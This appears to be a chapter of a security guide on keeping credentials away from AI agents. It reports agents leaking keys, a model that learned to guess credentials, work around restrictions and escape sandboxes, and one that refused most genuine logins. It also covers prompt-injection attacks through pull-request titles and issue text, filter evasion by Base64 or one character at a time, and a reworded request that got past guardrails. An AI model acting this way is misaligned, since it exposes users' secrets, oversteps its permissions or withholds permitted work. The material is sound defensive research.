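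A password that a person made up has no such form. Apiiro's tests of two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, suggest how much this matters. Of the 1,122 settings files that contained secrets, Gitleaks flagged 564, about half, according to toolpotion. TechSpot reports that 215, nearly one in five, escaped both scanners. The true share may be higher, since Apiiro could count only the secrets it had found itself. These scanners read stored files, but a filter on live output would rely on similar patterns and probably have similar gaps.

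A harness can search a script's output for the exact credentials it put into the script's environment, whatever they look like. This would catch a made-up password but not the tokens in the google-workspace example, because the script obtained those from Google while it was running, so the harness didn't have their values to search for. A pattern filter might catch them, since the script printed them next to the label "access_token". It makes sense to use both methods.

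Even together, these filters fail if the text has changed form. A script that prints a key in Base64, or one half at a time, will get it past most filters, and an attacker can inject an instruction to do either. Long random strings are common in programming and most are harmless, so a stricter filter that blanks out every one will soon get in the way of the agent's work.

In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents had also published more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that developers had asked for before-and-after screenshots of their changes, but GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a proposed change. The agents therefore created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them. Some of the images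 showed billing records and an internal payments console. Heaton notes that tools that detect passwords in code do not scan screenshots. In 93% of cases the repository was under an employee's personal name, where the company's checks would not find it.

Redacting tool output also affects only what passes from the tool to the model. In Chen and colleagues' study, 68 skills contained code that sent credentials straight to an attacker over the network. The agent's own software can bypass the filter too. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* describes how a researcher caught Grok Build, a coding agent from xAI, uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. The upload contained an unredacted test key and database password that the researcher had planted.

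A harness should have redaction, because it takes little effort to add and would stop many accidental leaks, such as those from debug lines. The harness should still keep the credential away from the script, because an attacker can get a secret past redaction in any form that the redaction doesn't recognise.

### Why a leaked key has to be replaced

People who find a key in a public file tend to delete it, but the key still works and most of the copies remain. Git keeps earlier versions of every file, so a secret deleted from the current code remains in older commits, as Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code* points out. GitHub's code search covers only the current version, so it can miss secrets that remain in the history. Saved conversations, published packages and the model provider's logs may also contain copies.

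Other people's copies are even harder to remove. A fork is a copy of a repository under someone else's account, and later deletions from the original do not affect it. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, SkillsMP removed all 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases where a credential was written into the files. But more than 50 forks still contained the credentials that 107 repositories had removed. Malicious code spread the same way. One payload appeared in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

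The study describes the credentials in those forks as active but reports no test of whether any service still accepted them. Whether they still work matters more than the number of forks. Revoking a key makes every copy useless, including copies nobody knows about, because the service no longer accepts it. If the developer only deleted the key from the original repository, anyone who finds it in a fork can still use it.

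Many owners evidently do not revoke leaked keys quickly, if at all. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. According to Docker, the malicious code looked for a coding agent on the victim's machine, started it with its permission prompts turned off and told it to list files likely to contain keys. The malware then uploaded what it found to public repositories under the victims' accounts. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in these repositories, and more than 1,100 of them still worked when it checked. GitGuardian also reports that 64% of leaked secrets were still valid after four years. Thieves can act much faster. According to toolpotion, the security research group Unit 42 described a case in which a leaked key was resold within minutes.

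To replace a leaked key, the owner creates a new one, gives it to every program that needs it, and revokes the old one. For a payment key, it may be wise to revoke first and accept an hour without card payments. With OAuth, the owner must also revoke the refresh token, or whoever holds it can keep requesting new access tokens. The owner should then check the service's records for anything done with the old key after it leaked, since revoking it does not undo those actions.

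Whoever replaces a leaked key also has to find out how it leaked. If the skill still contains the debug line that printed the old one, the new key will be in the model's context the next time the script runs.

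## Tests of how models treat credentials within their reach

A developer who leaves a credential where a model can reach it may hope that the model will protect it. The imaginary shop could tell its support assistant never to reveal the payment key, and could choose a model trained to resist requests for it. Models have become much better at this since 2024, so relying on them is less risky than it used to be.

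The argument against relying on a model to protect a secret has four premises. A secret that the model can read may affect what it writes. Attackers can influence what the model reads. Even a strong tendency to refuse will fail on some inputs. And attackers can try many inputs. If all four are true, an attacker who keeps trying will probably get the secret, and neither instructions nor training can block access the way a separate user account does. The argument no longer applies if a developer can make any one of the premises false.

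### A competition to protect six characters

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest, held by an academic conference on machine learning security, in which teams defended secrets and then tried to steal one another's. Each secret was a six-character string in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2. A team could write instructions for the model, a Python filter for its output, and a further filter that used a language model. The organisers rejected any defence that spoiled ordinary answers, since a chatbot could otherwise protect its secret by refusing every request. They accepted 44 defences, and attackers broke each at least once.

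The best defences relied little on the model following instructions. Hestia, one of the winning teams, planted decoy secrets in the prompt. Its filter removed the real secret, even with small changes in spelling, and capitalised the remaining text, which hid the original mix of upper and lower case. Attackers got around filters like this by asking for the secret one character per line, with a note on whether each was a capital. Like redaction of a script's output, the filters caught only the forms of the secret that their designers had foreseen.

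Of 137,063 attack chats, 5,461 (about 4%) succeeded. This rate doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary chatbot, because the attackers knew there was a secret and could practise on copies containing dummy ones. The models are also long out of date, so the competition can't show how readily a current model would reveal a secret. But the filters' weakness did not depend on the model being weak, because a more capable model can follow a more elaborate request to disguise the text.

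The shop can make the premise about output false by keeping the payment key usable only, which leaves the model with nothing to disguise.

### When the user types the attacker's instructions

Anyone can write to the shop's assistant, but attackers can also influence an agent that takes instructions only from a company's own staff. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, as colleagues often do. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told Claude to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. The team then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

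Anthropic's defences in the model depend on the user's intent, and check for signs that something other than the user, such as a web page or a tool result, is steering the agent. Here the user typed the instruction, so the classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have done the same with that script. This may be a little generous, since some contractors would have asked why a setup step needed to send a password file to a stranger. Anthropic concludes that only controls outside the model would have worked, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the file out of reach.

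The 24 successes came from one prompt that already worked, so they do not measure how often phishing works in general. But an attacker would also look for one prompt that works and reuse it. The prompt was still a hazard after the exercise. Employees discussed it on Anthropic's internal Slack until somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team members added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

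The same trick could reach the shop's nightly catalogue job if an employee pasted a stranger's text into the product notes.

### Refusals that do not last

Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people often control through the chat service Telegram, with several different models. Both work for Okta, Auth0's parent company, which sells products for managing agents' access. They describe single episodes and give no rates, but the episodes show that the same kind of agent can protect credentials on one occasion and expose them on another. One agent acknowledged that it had live credentials in its context and refused to write code that would expose them. Another, when asked for the refresh token of a test Gmail account, posted it in the chat, then warned that it was no longer safe and that the user should revoke it.

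In a further test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kirk and Daly played an attacker who had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The agent agreed that showing a token in the chat would be risky and displayed it in a window on the computer instead. The researchers then restarted the agent, which cleared its context, and asked for a screenshot. The agent sent one that showed the token. It no longer had any record of why the window was sensitive, and the request itself seemed harmless. Splitting up a request also helped attackers at SaTML, where about 15% of the successful chats took four or more messages, compared with about 6% of the failed ones.

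Training affects how models treat credentials. Kirk and Daly also used dolphin-mistral, a small model designed to work without the usual restrictions. They told the agent to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business, and it put all its passwords and keys into the email address box, though no one had asked for them.

Removing the randomness from how a model picks its words does not make its refusals reliable. The same input will always get the same answer, but an attacker can change the input, and nobody can list in advance the inputs that will get past a refusal.

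### What many attempts add up to

The strongest evidence for trusting the model is that single attacks now rarely succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, maintained by the security company Gray Swan, roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts each try to the results of the last, the success rate was 5 to 6%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives much higher rates for a model only a few releases older: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

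If each of *n* attempts has the same, independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 100, this gives 9.5%. The reported 5 to 6% is lower, even though an adaptive attacker should do better than one who guesses blindly.

Rounding may explain the gap. If "roughly 0.1%" was really 0.06%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 5.8%. Or the scenarios may differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed on 1.2% of attempts in one scenario out of twelve and never in the other eleven. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts an attack has succeeded in only 5.8% of scenarios. Rounding can't explain the Opus 4.5 result, because independent attempts at 4.7% would have reached 99% by the hundredth, and the actual figure was 63%. Some of its scenarios must have been much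 harder than others. Repeated attempts may therefore succeed quickly against some deployments and keep failing against others, and the shop can't easily tell which kind it has built.

The shop can limit attempts by blocking a customer who keeps trying. This helps, but an attacker can spread attempts over many targets, for example by sending one email to a thousand inboxes. Anyone who can buy access to the same model can also test attacks on a private copy of a similar assistant, where the shop will never see the failures, and then send only the one that worked.

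Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports both very low and very high figures for the model. On an updated Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against it 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. A team that has to leave a secret within a model's reach should therefore choose the model with some care.

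The high figures come from a test with an automated attacker. Gray Swan trained the attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic turned on probes, a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, the success rate fell to 13% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

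Without the probes, attacks succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request. Fable 5.1 has a filter against cybersecurity misuse that passes suspect requests to Opus 4.8, and the filter diverted about 64% of the requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those attacks worked, though Fable 5.1 might have done worse on the requests that were diverted. Customers who use Fable 5.1 get both the filter and the older model, so the 57% is the relevant number for them.

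Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one, who would not know the target's setup and would risk detection with each attempt. That is reasonable for the shop's private assistant but less convincing for a coding agent working on public code, because a real attacker can install the same agent and download the same code.

Some tests have found no successful attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. In September, with the safeguards in Claude's own products switched on, Fable 5.1 also resisted every attack in 110 browser scenarios. But red teamers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 after fifteen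 attempts rose from 2.0% at its release to 4.8% in the September results, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also begun to test with the fallback to older models, so the new attacks may not account for all of the rise.

The setting in which a model is most vulnerable also varies between models. In February, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded in 2 of 14 graphical scenarios and 38 of 40 coding scenarios, although the coding attacker was new and stronger.

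Buyers of other models often cannot make such comparisons. VentureBeat compared four large developers in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic published rates over repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google gave none for injection. The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November.

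Companies give employees passwords even though people sometimes leak them. An agent that falls for one injected instruction in a thousand may well do better than a tired employee. But an attacker can try ten thousand emails on a copy of the agent overnight, which isn't possible with an employee. Companies also limit what each employee's password can do, and the same precaution makes sense for agents.

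### Telling a phishing page from a genuine one

Injection tests measure whether a model obeys a planted instruction. A phishing page can collect a password without one, because an agent trying to finish its task will fill in a login form. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would withhold passwords from fake pages and still log in to real ones.

The test uses 15 invented services, including banks, shops and health providers, whose web pages run in a local simulation. Each phishing page has one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled domain, a bare IP address or a certificate warning. In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to log in. In the autonomous setting, the agent has the user's account details and sorts an inbox in which one email leads to a login page. Each phishing task in these two settings has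 a genuine counterpart with the same service and style of request. In the recovery setting, a phishing email concerns a real matter that the user needs to deal with, and the agent can find the correct address in the account records or an older email.

The leak rate is the share of phishing runs in which the agent submitted any of the user's account information. The false-refusal rate is the share of genuine runs in which it submitted no form. Both rates come from a log of what the pages received, so what an agent says it did has no effect on its score. Recovery means the agent logged in at the correct address without leaking anything.

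| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% | 5.7% |
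| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 8.2% |

Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% in the directed setting to 1.8% in the autonomous one, but its false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. It leaked less mainly because it hardly logged in to anything. All the other models changed in the same direction, but by less.

"False refusal" is a harsh term for some of these results. In the autonomous setting, nobody had asked the agent to log in, and many people would prefer that an assistant tell them about an email from their bank rather than act on it. In the recovery setting, Opus 4.8 never leaked and never recovered, but it flagged the request in 722 of 768 cases. That is a failure only if the user wanted the job done without further questions. GPT-5-mini recovered most often but also leaked in 10.4% of cases.

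The average leak rates include pages with the right domain but no encryption, which Ahmed and colleagues count as phishing. Most models did worst on these pages. In the directed setting, Opus 4.8 leaked on 90.6% of them, against 9.4% of pages with a misspelled domain. Sending a password unencrypted is a mistake, since anyone on the network path can read it, but it is different from sending the password to an impostor. Without these pages, the average leak rate falls from 31.2% to about 23% for Opus 4.8, and from 19.9% to about 10% for Sonnet 5.

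The services are fictional, so the models also could not know the correct domains from their training, as they would for a real bank. If an invented bank's real site ends in ".example" and the fake one in ".invalid", nothing in the address shows which is genuine. The researchers withheld the correct domains in half of the directed runs, which probably made those leak rates higher than they would be for well-known services.

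In another condition, the agent was given the expected domain and told to compare it with the page's domain before entering a password. In the directed setting, this improved both measures for five of the seven models. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4% and its false refusals from 25.0% to 1.6%. Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 46.9% to 12.0% and its false refusals from 18.8% to zero. The instruction mentioned only the domain, and unencrypted pages made up 12.5% of the phishing tasks, so Opus 4.8's remaining leak rate is about what one would expect if it failed only on those pages.

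General advice to act safely and use good judgement did far less. In the directed setting, it changed no model's leak rate by more than eight percentage points, and the rate rose for Opus 4.8 and Llama. When the user asked the agent to be suspicious of the link, GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but the share of genuine pages it failed to log in to rose from 0% to 46.9%.

So a safe agent needs to know where a password belongs, and telling it to be careful is a poor substitute. Ordinary software is also suited to comparing two domains. A browser's password manager does this before offering to fill in a form, and a persuasive email doesn't change the result. If the shop knows which addresses may receive a credential, it can enforce that limit in code instead of relying on the model.

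### Credentials nobody gave the model

An agent can also do harm with a credential without disclosing it. It may find one that the user did not mean it to have and use it to finish its task. This can happen without an attacker, so resistance to prompt injection does not prevent it.

Kirk and Daly saw a mild case when they asked an agent to search the social network X on a computer whose browser was already logged in. The agent opened a separate browser that was not logged in, then accepted a suggestion to copy the login cookies, which work much like bearer tokens, from the first one. It had no instruction to look for cookies before that suggestion. The copying failed for technical reasons. In another test, the owner of a Mac had at some point chosen "always allow" for certain entries in its password store to save a few clicks. That permission also applied to the agent, which ran on Claude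 Sonnet 4.5, so it could fetch a Wi-Fi password and pass it to the attacker who was giving it orders.

While training the model behind Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that some environments had inadvertently rewarded it for guessing credentials, and that this behaviour had spread to other environments. The company has removed the faulty environments from later training. The company also found that the model worked around a restriction to complete a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the internal responses it monitored.

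Better models may not solve the problem. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at reaching a goal by routes that nobody thought to forbid, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Claude Code's auto mode stops about 83% of such overeager behaviour and lets the rest through.

Suppose the shop's assistant cannot issue a refund because the payment service rejects the request. If it can read the configuration file, it may find an administrator's key there and retry with it. It would not have revealed the key to the customer, and it might truthfully report that it had solved the problem. The shop should probably instruct the assistant to use only the credentials assigned to each task, since it will follow that instruction most of the time. But moving the administrator's key to an account the assistant cannot read takes perhaps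 an afternoon, and prevents it from using that key even when it ignores the instruction.

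## GitHub Actions: agents that shared a machine with secrets, and a design that separates them

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs for software projects that keep their code on GitHub. Developers began adding agents to these jobs, on machines that already held the projects' keys. In April 2026, researchers showed that a stranger could obtain such keys by writing a title or a comment. A month earlier, GitHub had published the security design of a separate product, Agentic Workflows, which runs the agent in a container without the keys.

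### Why the steps of a job can read one another's secrets

A workflow is a file in which developers list the steps to run when a particular event happens, such as a proposed change to the code. When that event happens, GitHub starts a temporary virtual machine, called a runner, carries out the steps on it and then discards it. The imaginary shop might have one workflow that tests each change to its website and another that puts the new version online.

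The second workflow needs a password for the shop's server. Developers commonly pass such secrets to a job as environment variables, and Actions also gives each job a GitHub token for tasks such as posting its test results. GitHub's *Under the hood*, the March post that sets out the Agentic Workflows design, explains that everything in a job shares one trust domain by default, so every process on the machine can read the environment variables and configuration files that contain keys.

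Some of those processes run code that the shop did not write. A workflow can include an "action", a step that somebody else has packaged and published, by naming it in a single line. Houwing (2026), in *A trust checklist for GitHub Actions*, points out that this line runs another person's code with whatever token the workflow gives it. Houwing thinks actions deserve at least as much scrutiny as the libraries in a finished product but get considerably less.

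For fixed scripts, sharing a machine is mostly a convenience. One step downloads the code, another compiles it, and later steps can use the files and logins that earlier ones left behind. GitHub describes the shared trust domain as a feature for this kind of automation because it makes steps easy to combine and fast to run. A team can read a script in advance, and the script will do much the same thing each time it runs. If a stranger writes "please print the server password" in a bug report, a properly written script will store or count the report without acting on the request.

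An agent that reads the same bug report may follow instructions in it. The agent usually has a tool for running commands, because it can hardly work on code without one, so it can reach every key on the machine. On a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can write a bug report.

### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found the attack with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan called it "Comment and Control", after "command and control", the usual name for the channel attackers use to direct malware on other people's machines. In this attack, the attacker's instructions reached the agent through ordinary project text on GitHub, and the agent sent the stolen keys back through GitHub too.

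A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code, and an issue is a bug report or request with a thread of comments. The table combines the accounts in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

| Agent | Text that carried the attack | Credentials exposed |
|---|---|---|
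| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title and comments of an issue | A Gemini API key |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Text in an issue that GitHub does not display to human readers | Four credentials, including a GitHub token and a Copilot token |

Anthropic's agent, which checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities, published the keys as a security finding. Google's agent posted its own key as a comment on the issue. Both ran automatically when the text appeared, but the attack on Copilot required a project member to assign the issue to the agent. Guan also got past all three runtime protections that GitHub had built around Copilot.

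The stolen credentials differed in how useful they were to a thief. The token that Actions issues to a job stops working soon after the job ends, unlike a model provider's key. A thief has to use the token quickly, but with the right permissions a few minutes may be enough to change a project's code.

Actions also has a default protection that would have blocked some of these attacks. It ordinarily withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, as OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes, and most strangers' proposals come from forks. But a model needs a key to call its provider, so an owner who wants it to review strangers' changes has to choose a setting that supplies secrets. That setting removes the protection where it is needed.

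The security company Aikido had described a similar pattern in December 2025, in which workflows put untrusted text into an agent's prompt and gave the agent privileged tools. It found at least five Fortune 500 companies with the problem. Google's repository for Gemini CLI was also affected, and Google fixed it within four days. Aikido sells a scanner for such workflows, so it has an interest in finding many, but Guan's results for three large vendors suggest that it did not exaggerate the basic danger.

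### How the vendors responded

All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also take GitHub tokens. After learning that it could, Anthropic raised its severity rating for the flaw, which it considered critical, from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first replied that it knew of the issue and could not reproduce it, then reopened the report and paid $500 in March. It classified the flaw as a known architectural limitation.

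None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners look for, though Anthropic revised the security notes in its documentation. Many projects pin an action to one version, partly to avoid malicious updates like LiteLLM's, and projects pinned to an unsafe version were unlikely to learn of the problem.

The fixes Guan described to SecurityWeek were narrow. Google added protective wording to the model's instructions and left its tools unchanged. Anthropic removed one tool, but Guan thinks a security reviewer should have only the tools it needs for reviewing. Guan expects that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work with different text, but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

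GitHub's description of the problem as "architectural" is fair, because each agent read strangers' text, could run commands, and shared a machine with keys. The agent's job required reading that text, so that part couldn't be removed. Better instructions make the agent less likely to obey an attacker, as the tests of recent models show, but the keys are still on the same machine.

A firewall would not have been enough either, because an agent that reviews code has to publish its review on GitHub. The firewall must therefore allow traffic to GitHub, and the keys can leave by the same route. According to Techzine, GitHub's March roadmap for Actions included an egress firewall and secrets with a narrower scope. The firewall would help against agents that send data to an attacker's server, and the narrower scope would reduce the number of jobs that receive a given key. Neither would protect a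 key that the agent's job needs if the agent can read the key and is allowed to post comments.

### From a sentence of English to a restricted job

GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, developed Agentic Workflows with Microsoft Research and a team from Microsoft's cloud business. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the developers contrast it with running a coding agent directly in an ordinary Actions workflow, which they say can give the agent broader permissions than its task needs. GitHub published the security design on 9 March 2026. The design assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

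Suppose the shop has published its delivery-date calculator as open-source code and wants a warning when somebody proposes a change that would break it. A sample workflow from GitHub does almost this. It runs when anyone opens a pull request. The agent can read the repository, and the only thing it can write is a new issue. The task, written as a single English sentence, is to check the project's list of dependencies for breaking changes.

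The developer writes all this in a text file, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary Actions workflow. The compiler can refuse unsafe settings before anything runs. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture* documentation, the compiler's strict mode rejects write permissions for the agent and network rules that use wildcards. The compiler also ties each outside action to an exact version, which addresses part of Houwing's complaint.

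When a stranger opens a pull request, the workflow first cleans up the text by removing web addresses that aren't on an approved list, neutralizing HTML tags, and truncating anything longer than half a megabyte. An instruction in plain English still passes through, because these rules can't distinguish it from an honest description of the change.

### One run, from the agent's container to the finished issue

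The agent starts in its own container. Its outbound traffic must pass through a firewall, which forwards requests to approved addresses and drops the rest. The program that sets up the firewall gives up its permission to change the network rules before it launches the agent.

The agent sends its model requests to a proxy in another container. The proxy holds the model provider's key and forwards the requests to the provider. GitHub's documentation describes this arrangement only for supported agents, so a developer who chooses an unsupported agent should check where its key goes.

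The agent uses tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs, called MCP servers. A gateway in a separate container starts each server in its own container and supplies its credential. In the shop's run, the agent requests the proposed change from GitHub's MCP server. The server fetches it with a GitHub token and returns the text, and the token never enters the agent's container.

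The agent also needs software from the runner, such as a compiler. It gets a largely read-only view of the runner's files, with some folders hidden.

When the agent finds a breaking change, it requests an issue. A component called safe outputs stores the request until the agent has exited. Ordinary software then checks that the workflow permits this kind of write and that the agent has stayed within its limit, such as three pull requests per run. It can also remove web addresses and anything that looks like a token. A second model, in a job that cannot write to the repository, examines the stored output for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can stop the run. If it approves, another job with permission to write issues creates the issue.

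| Part of the design | Secret it holds | What a hijacked agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's container | No model key or tool credential | Run any code there and read the project's files |
| Firewall | None | Send data to any approved address |
| Model proxy | The model provider's key | Make model requests at the shop's expense |
| Tool gateway and MCP servers | The GitHub token and other tool credentials | Call any permitted tool and read whatever its token can read |
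| View of the runner's files | Any credential in a file that the design fails to hide | Read that file |
| Safe outputs | No write token while the agent runs; a later job receives one | Propose false, offensive or subtly harmful content of a permitted kind |

If Anthropic's review agent had run like this, Guan's title might still have hijacked it. But if the developer had set up the workflow properly, the agent's container would have held no key to publish.

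### What a hijacked agent can do without a key

GitHub warns that the model proxy does not distinguish between callers inside the agent's container. If an attacker gets the agent to run a program there, that program can also use the shop's model account, but only during the run, since it never obtains the key. Rojas (2026) gives a default limit of 1,000 AI credits, or $10, per run in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. Where that limit applies, it should keep the bill small.

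Checking writes is harder, because ordinary software can easily count pull requests and remove web addresses but can't judge whether a warning about a breaking change is true. An attacker might get the agent to report a harmless proposal as dangerous or a dangerous one as harmless. The second model could notice some false reports, but it reads output that the attacker has influenced. By default it also uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that misleads one may well mislead the other. Developers can add conventional scanners such as TruffleHog at this stage, though Apiiro found gaps in such tools.

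The second model has no write permission, so an attacker who deceives it can at most get it to approve something the agent has already proposed. If the proposal is a pull request, a person still has to accept it before the project's code changes. That step protects the project much less when the person has forty similar requests waiting and may not read each change.

GitHub also keeps logs at each boundary. The firewall records destinations, the proxy records details of model requests, and the gateway records tool calls. GitHub also logs some actions inside the agent's container, such as reading environment variables. After an incident, these logs would let the shop reconstruct what happened. They do not stop the first harmful action, though GitHub points out that it could later block traffic anywhere it can observe it.

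### Giving the agent a compiler without giving it the machine

Keeping secrets from a coding agent involves what GitHub describes as "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility", because the agent needs compilers, interpreters, scripts and the project's files. Installing all of these again inside the agent's container would have duplicated the setup that Actions already performs on the runner, and the firewall would have had to allow more download sites.

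The March design shares the runner's own software instead. It gives the agent read-only access to the runner's file system, except for selected parts that GitHub has covered with empty folders. It starts the agent with chroot, a Unix facility that makes a process treat a chosen folder as the top of the file system. The agent can then run the runner's compiler from its usual location but can't alter it.

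The weakness of this method is that someone has to know which folders to cover. A May version of the documentation describes a somewhat different arrangement for agents that need more access. This arrangement shares only some of the system folders, which is safer because a folder that nobody thought about stays hidden. But it also lets the agent read and write the runner's home and temporary folders.

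Many programs save logins in the home folder. If the shop's workflow logs in to a private package registry before the agent starts, the login may be saved in a file there, and the agent could read it unless the design hides that file. A hijacked agent might also leave a file in a writable folder for a later step to pick up. The shop can avoid most of this by using a separate job for any step that needs a login.

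Developers can also undo the separation by accident when they set environment variables. GitHub's *Environment Variables* lists 13 contexts in which a developer can set them, including one for the whole workflow, one for the AI engine and one for the agent's sandbox. Having several is useful because a database container and an agent need different values. But a developer trying to fix a failed login may put the key in whichever context makes the error go away.

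### What the shop still has to trust

GitHub has to trust the runner's kernel, the hardware and the software that manages the containers to keep the containers apart. It also trusts the firewall, the model proxy and the tool gateway. According to the documentation, if this layer fails, the protections above it may fail too.

A flaw in the gateway could be especially serious because the gateway starts other containers through Docker's control socket, and on most systems access to that socket amounts to control of the machine. The gateway also has to accept requests from an agent that may be hijacked. It is a small program with a narrow job, so it is easier to secure than an agent, but an attacker who found a bug in it could probably take every credential in the run.

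Even then, the attacker would not have the token for creating the issue, because GitHub's own runners give each job a fresh machine and the token is not on the one where the agent ran. The attacker could tamper with the stored request, but the later checks would still apply to it. GitHub also discards the runner at the end, so the attacker would have to break in again for the next run. Companies that use their own machines as runners may not have either protection unless they have arranged for it.

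GitHub excludes side channels and covert channels from its threat model. A side channel reveals information through a side effect of a computation, such as how long it takes. A covert channel carries a message through something not meant to carry one. For instance, a hijacked agent could encode a private file in the timing of its requests to an approved site. The exclusion seems reasonable for most projects, because these attacks are slow and difficult, and an attacker who controls the agent usually has an easier route. A project with information valuable enough to justify such an attack would need stronger separation.

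Agentic Workflows entered general release on 28 October 2026, and Rojas reports that agents can now run in micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. An agent in a micro-VM would find it much harder to exploit a flaw in the runner's kernel.

### GitLost: private files through permitted access

In July 2026 the security company Noma showed how an agent in this product could publish a private file without obtaining any credential. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that Noma's researchers set up on their own repositories. When someone assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

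The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a sales executive's notes from a customer meeting. The notes included a question about the contents of a README, the introductory file of a project, in a private repository. After an automatic process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted it as a public comment. GitHub's guardrails had blocked the same request when it was made on its own, but a small change in wording got past them.

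The separation of credentials worked as intended here. The agent read the private file through a tool it was allowed to use and posted a comment, which the workflow also allowed. A filter that removes tokens would have found none in the README. An outsider only had to open an issue and wait for a person or an automated process to assign it.

Accounts of the incident differ on who was at fault. The Next Web's *GitLost* stresses that no code change can fix the flaw and that GitHub had not added the documentation warning Noma proposed. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more weight on the workflow's broad permissions and notes that GitHub's guidance already recommended narrow ones. The second account is more convincing about the cause, because no wording could have made the agent fetch the private file if its token had covered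 only the public repository.

But a warning would still have been useful, because part of the product's appeal is that it can work across repositories. When GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in June, it quoted Alex Devka of the car retailer Carvana, who valued being able to apply agents to changes that span multiple repositories. A company that uses agents this way has to give them broad read access, which is dangerous when the agents also read text from strangers and can post publicly.

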